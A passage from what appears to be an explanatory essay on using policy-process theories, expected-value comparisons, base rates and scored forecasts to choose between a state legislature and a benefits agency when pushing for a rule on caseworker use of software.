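| Prepare proposals early | Plausible | Old proposals shaped financial reform in 2010, but nobody counts those that were ready and never used |
| Expect core beliefs to hold | Plausible | Studies found both stability and defection |
| Look for allies among people under threat | Plausible | It fits the Idaho law, which is one case |
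| Prefer small venues for cheap, quiet issues | Plausible | Case studies suggest it, without a controlled comparison |
| Start in a state that others follow | Plausible, weakly | It worked for older policies, but states copy few AI bills from one another |
| When policy will change | Unsupported | The theorists themselves disclaim it |
| Who will win | Unsupported | Most of the theories' answers fit either outcome |
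| What the law will contain | Unsupported | Amendments can replace a bill's purpose, as in New York's LOADinG Act |
| What effect the law will have | Unsupported | The theories mostly end at adoption |

The supported advice is mostly about facts that anyone could look up, but knowing a theory helps people think to look them up. A newcomer to benefits policy might think only of the legislature, while someone who knows about venue shopping will also check whether a court, an auditor or the federal agency that pays part of the cost has authority over staffing. Someone who finds five venues still needs a way to rank them.

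If the plausible advice turns out to be wrong, she will have lost little by following it. A draft rule takes perhaps two weeks to write and is useful in every venue on her list. She should be most careful with advisers on the unsupported part of the table, because an adviser who has just explained the veto points correctly may predict, just as confidently, that a policy window will open in the spring.

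### Choosing between two venues

Suppose the researcher has narrowed her list to two venues. Venue A is a state legislature, which could pass the caseworker rule as law. Venue B is the benefits agency, which is consulting on its own operating rules and could adopt a weaker version of it. She values the law at 100 and the agency's rule at 30, because the agency's rule covers less and the next director could withdraw it.

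| Venue | Chance of success | Worth if it succeeds | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the legislature | 2–20% | 100 | 2–20 |
| B, the agency | 10–15% | 30 | 3–4.5 |

The range for A is wide because finding a sponsor and passing the bill are both uncertain. If she has a one-in-eight chance of finding a sponsor and the bill then has the usual 16% chance of passing, A's chance is 2%. If she has an even chance of finding a sponsor and the bill then has a 39% chance of passing, which is the share of "responsible governance" bills that had passed by October 2025, A's chance is about 20%.

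A is the better choice if its chance is above 4.5%, and B is better if A's chance is below 3%. In between, the answer depends on where B falls in its range. She doesn't need to know whether A's chance is 8% or 18%, since she would choose A either way.

If she thought every value from 2% to 20% equally likely, she could choose the legislature, because A would be worth 11 on average, against 3.75 for B, and B would turn out better only about one time in ten. But the evidence doesn't support every value in that range equally. Her earlier guess, a 30% chance of finding a sponsor and then a 16% chance of passage, gives about 4.8%, barely above the point where the ranking changes.

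Punctuated equilibrium theory can't help her work out which side of 4% she is on, because she has already allowed for the extra friction in a legislature. Comparing dates is more useful. If the law that funds the agency's software expires in 2028 and her money runs out in 2027, A's chance is probably near the bottom of its range.

Diffusion research can help estimate the value of A's success. If six other states tended to follow this one, and its passing the rule made each of them 5 percentage points more likely to adopt it, that would add an expected 0.3 adoptions and raise the value of A's success from 100 to 130. The point at which A beats B would then fall from 3–4.5% to about 2.3–3.5%. But states seem to copy few AI bills from one another, so she shouldn't count on those followers.

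The most useful clue is the coalition framework's claim that a government won't reverse the core of its own programme. If the governor introduced the software as a flagship reform, the rule looks like a reversal. The Washington lobbying study gives rough numbers for the same idea, based on the White House's position. Multiplying its figures by a 30% chance of finding a sponsor gives the following.

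| Governor's position, if it works like the White House's | Chance of significant change | A's chance | Better venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defends the present arrangement | 6% | 1.7% | B |
| Takes no side | 13% | 4.0% | Too close to call |
| Wants change | 58% | 17.5% | A |

These figures come from a small number of federal issues, not from state bills. They also understate the contrast, because legislators are more likely to sponsor bills the governor likes. But the governor's position accounts for nearly all of A's range, and the researcher can probably learn that position from a few phone calls to the governor's office, the union and a friendly reporter.

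The values of 100 and 30 matter as much as the chances, and the theories don't help her estimate them. If she valued the agency's rule at 60 instead of 30, A would need a chance of 6–9% to beat it. To choose between 30 and 60, she would have to find out how long such rules last and whether managers obey them. Former agency staff could tell her more about that than political scientists could.

### A procedure for the year

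She could start by spending at most two weeks mapping the subsystem. *A stakeholder analysis of Colorado climate and energy issues* (Elgin and Weible, 2013) used the coalition framework for a similar job. For each organisation, she needs to know what authority it has, what it did about the last few bills of this kind, and what it stands to lose. AI policy may not have much of a record. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues) distinguishes mature subsystems from "nascent" ones that form around new issues such as a disruptive technology. A nascent subsystem may not have settled sides, in which case she should leave those entries blank instead of guessing.

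Next she needs a base rate for each venue, and she may have to work one out herself. Suppose she reads the agency's last 40 consultations and finds that it adopted an outsider's substantive proposal in five of them. That is 12.5%, in the middle of her range for B. But with only 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 27%, so B could be worth anywhere from 1.3 to 8. To justify a range as narrow as 10–15% by counting, she would need about 670 consultations. People often give narrow ranges for the venue they know best, which can make B look safer than it is.

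Then she writes down dated forecasts for the steps along the way as well as the final vote, each with a rule for deciding whether it came true. For example, she might give a 30% chance that a legislator agrees in writing to sponsor the rule by 31 March, 15% that a committee holds a hearing on it by 30 June, and 70% that the union testifies in favour if the hearing takes place. Where a theory gives her a reason to depart from the base rate, she should record both numbers. If the coalition framework persuades her to raise the union's figure from 50% to 70%, she can later check which was closer.

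If the ranking is still fragile, splitting the year between venues may be better than choosing one. Suppose a full year's work gives A a 5% chance and B a 12.5% chance, with expected values of 5 and 3.75. If half a year in each venue gives half the chance, splitting is worth 4.4, less than the 5 from spending the whole year on A. Splitting is better if half a year gives more than about 57% of the chance a full year would. That could easily be true of a consultation, where a good submission takes six weeks and the rest is waiting. It is less likely in a legislature, where an advocate who leaves in June may miss the amendments in August. Each extra venue also takes effort to enter because, according to an LSE (2019) blog post on advice to academics, venues have different cultures and networks.

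She should also decide in advance what would make her change the plan. Suppose she starts out thinking the legislature is equally likely to be friendly, with each office she approaches having a 10% chance of taking up the rule, or unfriendly, with each having a 1% chance. The probability that it is friendly falls from 50% to 28% after ten refusals and to 13% after twenty, so she might resolve to move to the agency after fifteen. If she doesn't fix the number beforehand, she will probably keep approaching offices because she has already spent four months on the legislature.

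At the end of the year she can calculate a Brier score for the forecasts and compare them with the base rates she wrote down. Twenty forecasts will show whether she is wildly overconfident, though they won't prove that she has skill. The final outcome is much less informative. If a good plan succeeds 10% of the time and a poor one 5%, a failure should lower her confidence that the plan was good only from 50% to about 49%.

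In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), an article for foundations that fund advocacy, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt explained why it is so hard to evaluate. The same tactics can succeed one year and fail the next for reasons unrelated to the advocates. Results may take a decade to arrive, and several groups will claim the credit. Opponents also adapt to successful tactics, which may then stop working. Teles and Schmitt concluded that evaluating advocacy is a craft that depends on judgement. They advised funders to look at whether an organisation can adapt over many years, rather than whether one campaign met its targets, and to spread their funding.

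Spreading bets suits a foundation better than it suits the researcher. A foundation that funds 20 independent projects, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. The researcher has only one project, and it will most likely fail. If the foundation judges her by the result, it will learn almost nothing about her judgement and will teach its other grantees to choose easy targets.

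Scored forecasts answer part of Teles and Schmitt's objection, because they give a funder something to assess besides luck. Advocates can game them too, by forecasting only what everybody already expects, so the comparison with a base rate matters. Scored forecasts also omit some things Teles and Schmitt cared about, such as whether other people in the field trust the advocate.

### Is it only common sense?

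Oliver and Cairney write that the eight standard recommendations seem like common sense but hide major inconsistencies. A sceptical lobbyist could agree with the first point and say that she has always found out who decides, built relationships and kept a draft ready, and that the theories add only vocabulary. But common sense doesn't settle how to follow one of the recommendations, which is to decide whether to be an issue advocate or an honest broker. The researcher could follow it by helping the union draft its bill or by submitting neutral evidence to the agency.

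Sensible-sounding sayings can also justify either waiting for a scandal ("timing is everything") or starting at once ("the early bird catches the worm"). Research has value where it shows that a common belief is wrong. In Washington, resources barely predicted who won a lobbying fight, though many people expect the richer side to win. Researchers have also found no sign that states copy AI laws from their neighbours, though many people would expect them to.

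The lobbyist would mostly be right to object that these findings came from counting, not from theory. The theories helped identify what to count, but the researcher can use the counts without them.

Simple models may help people work together even if they predict nothing. In Mercer, Ayres and colleagues' *Learning Policy, Doing Policy* (2021), Andrew Maurer describes writing a policy handbook for staff when Australia's communications department reorganised. He based it on the policy cycle, a version of the stages model that Sabatier wanted to replace. He thought a theory stressing complexity might be more accurate but wouldn't help people do their work. The managers were lukewarm until they began using the handbook to settle which team did what. In the same book, Cairney argues that the cycle is too unrealistic to give much guidance, though he keeps its functions as a checklist. An agreed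 list of steps may similarly help a researcher who shares a plan with a union and two charities.

She can test with little effort whether the theories help her choose. She writes down her ranking of the venues and her reasons before reading any of the theories or drawing the map, then does it again afterwards. If the ranking hasn't changed, the theories didn't help her choose, though they may have improved her understanding. A foundation that asked 30 grantees to do the same would learn how often theory changes a plan, and after a few years it could check whether the changed plans got further than the others.
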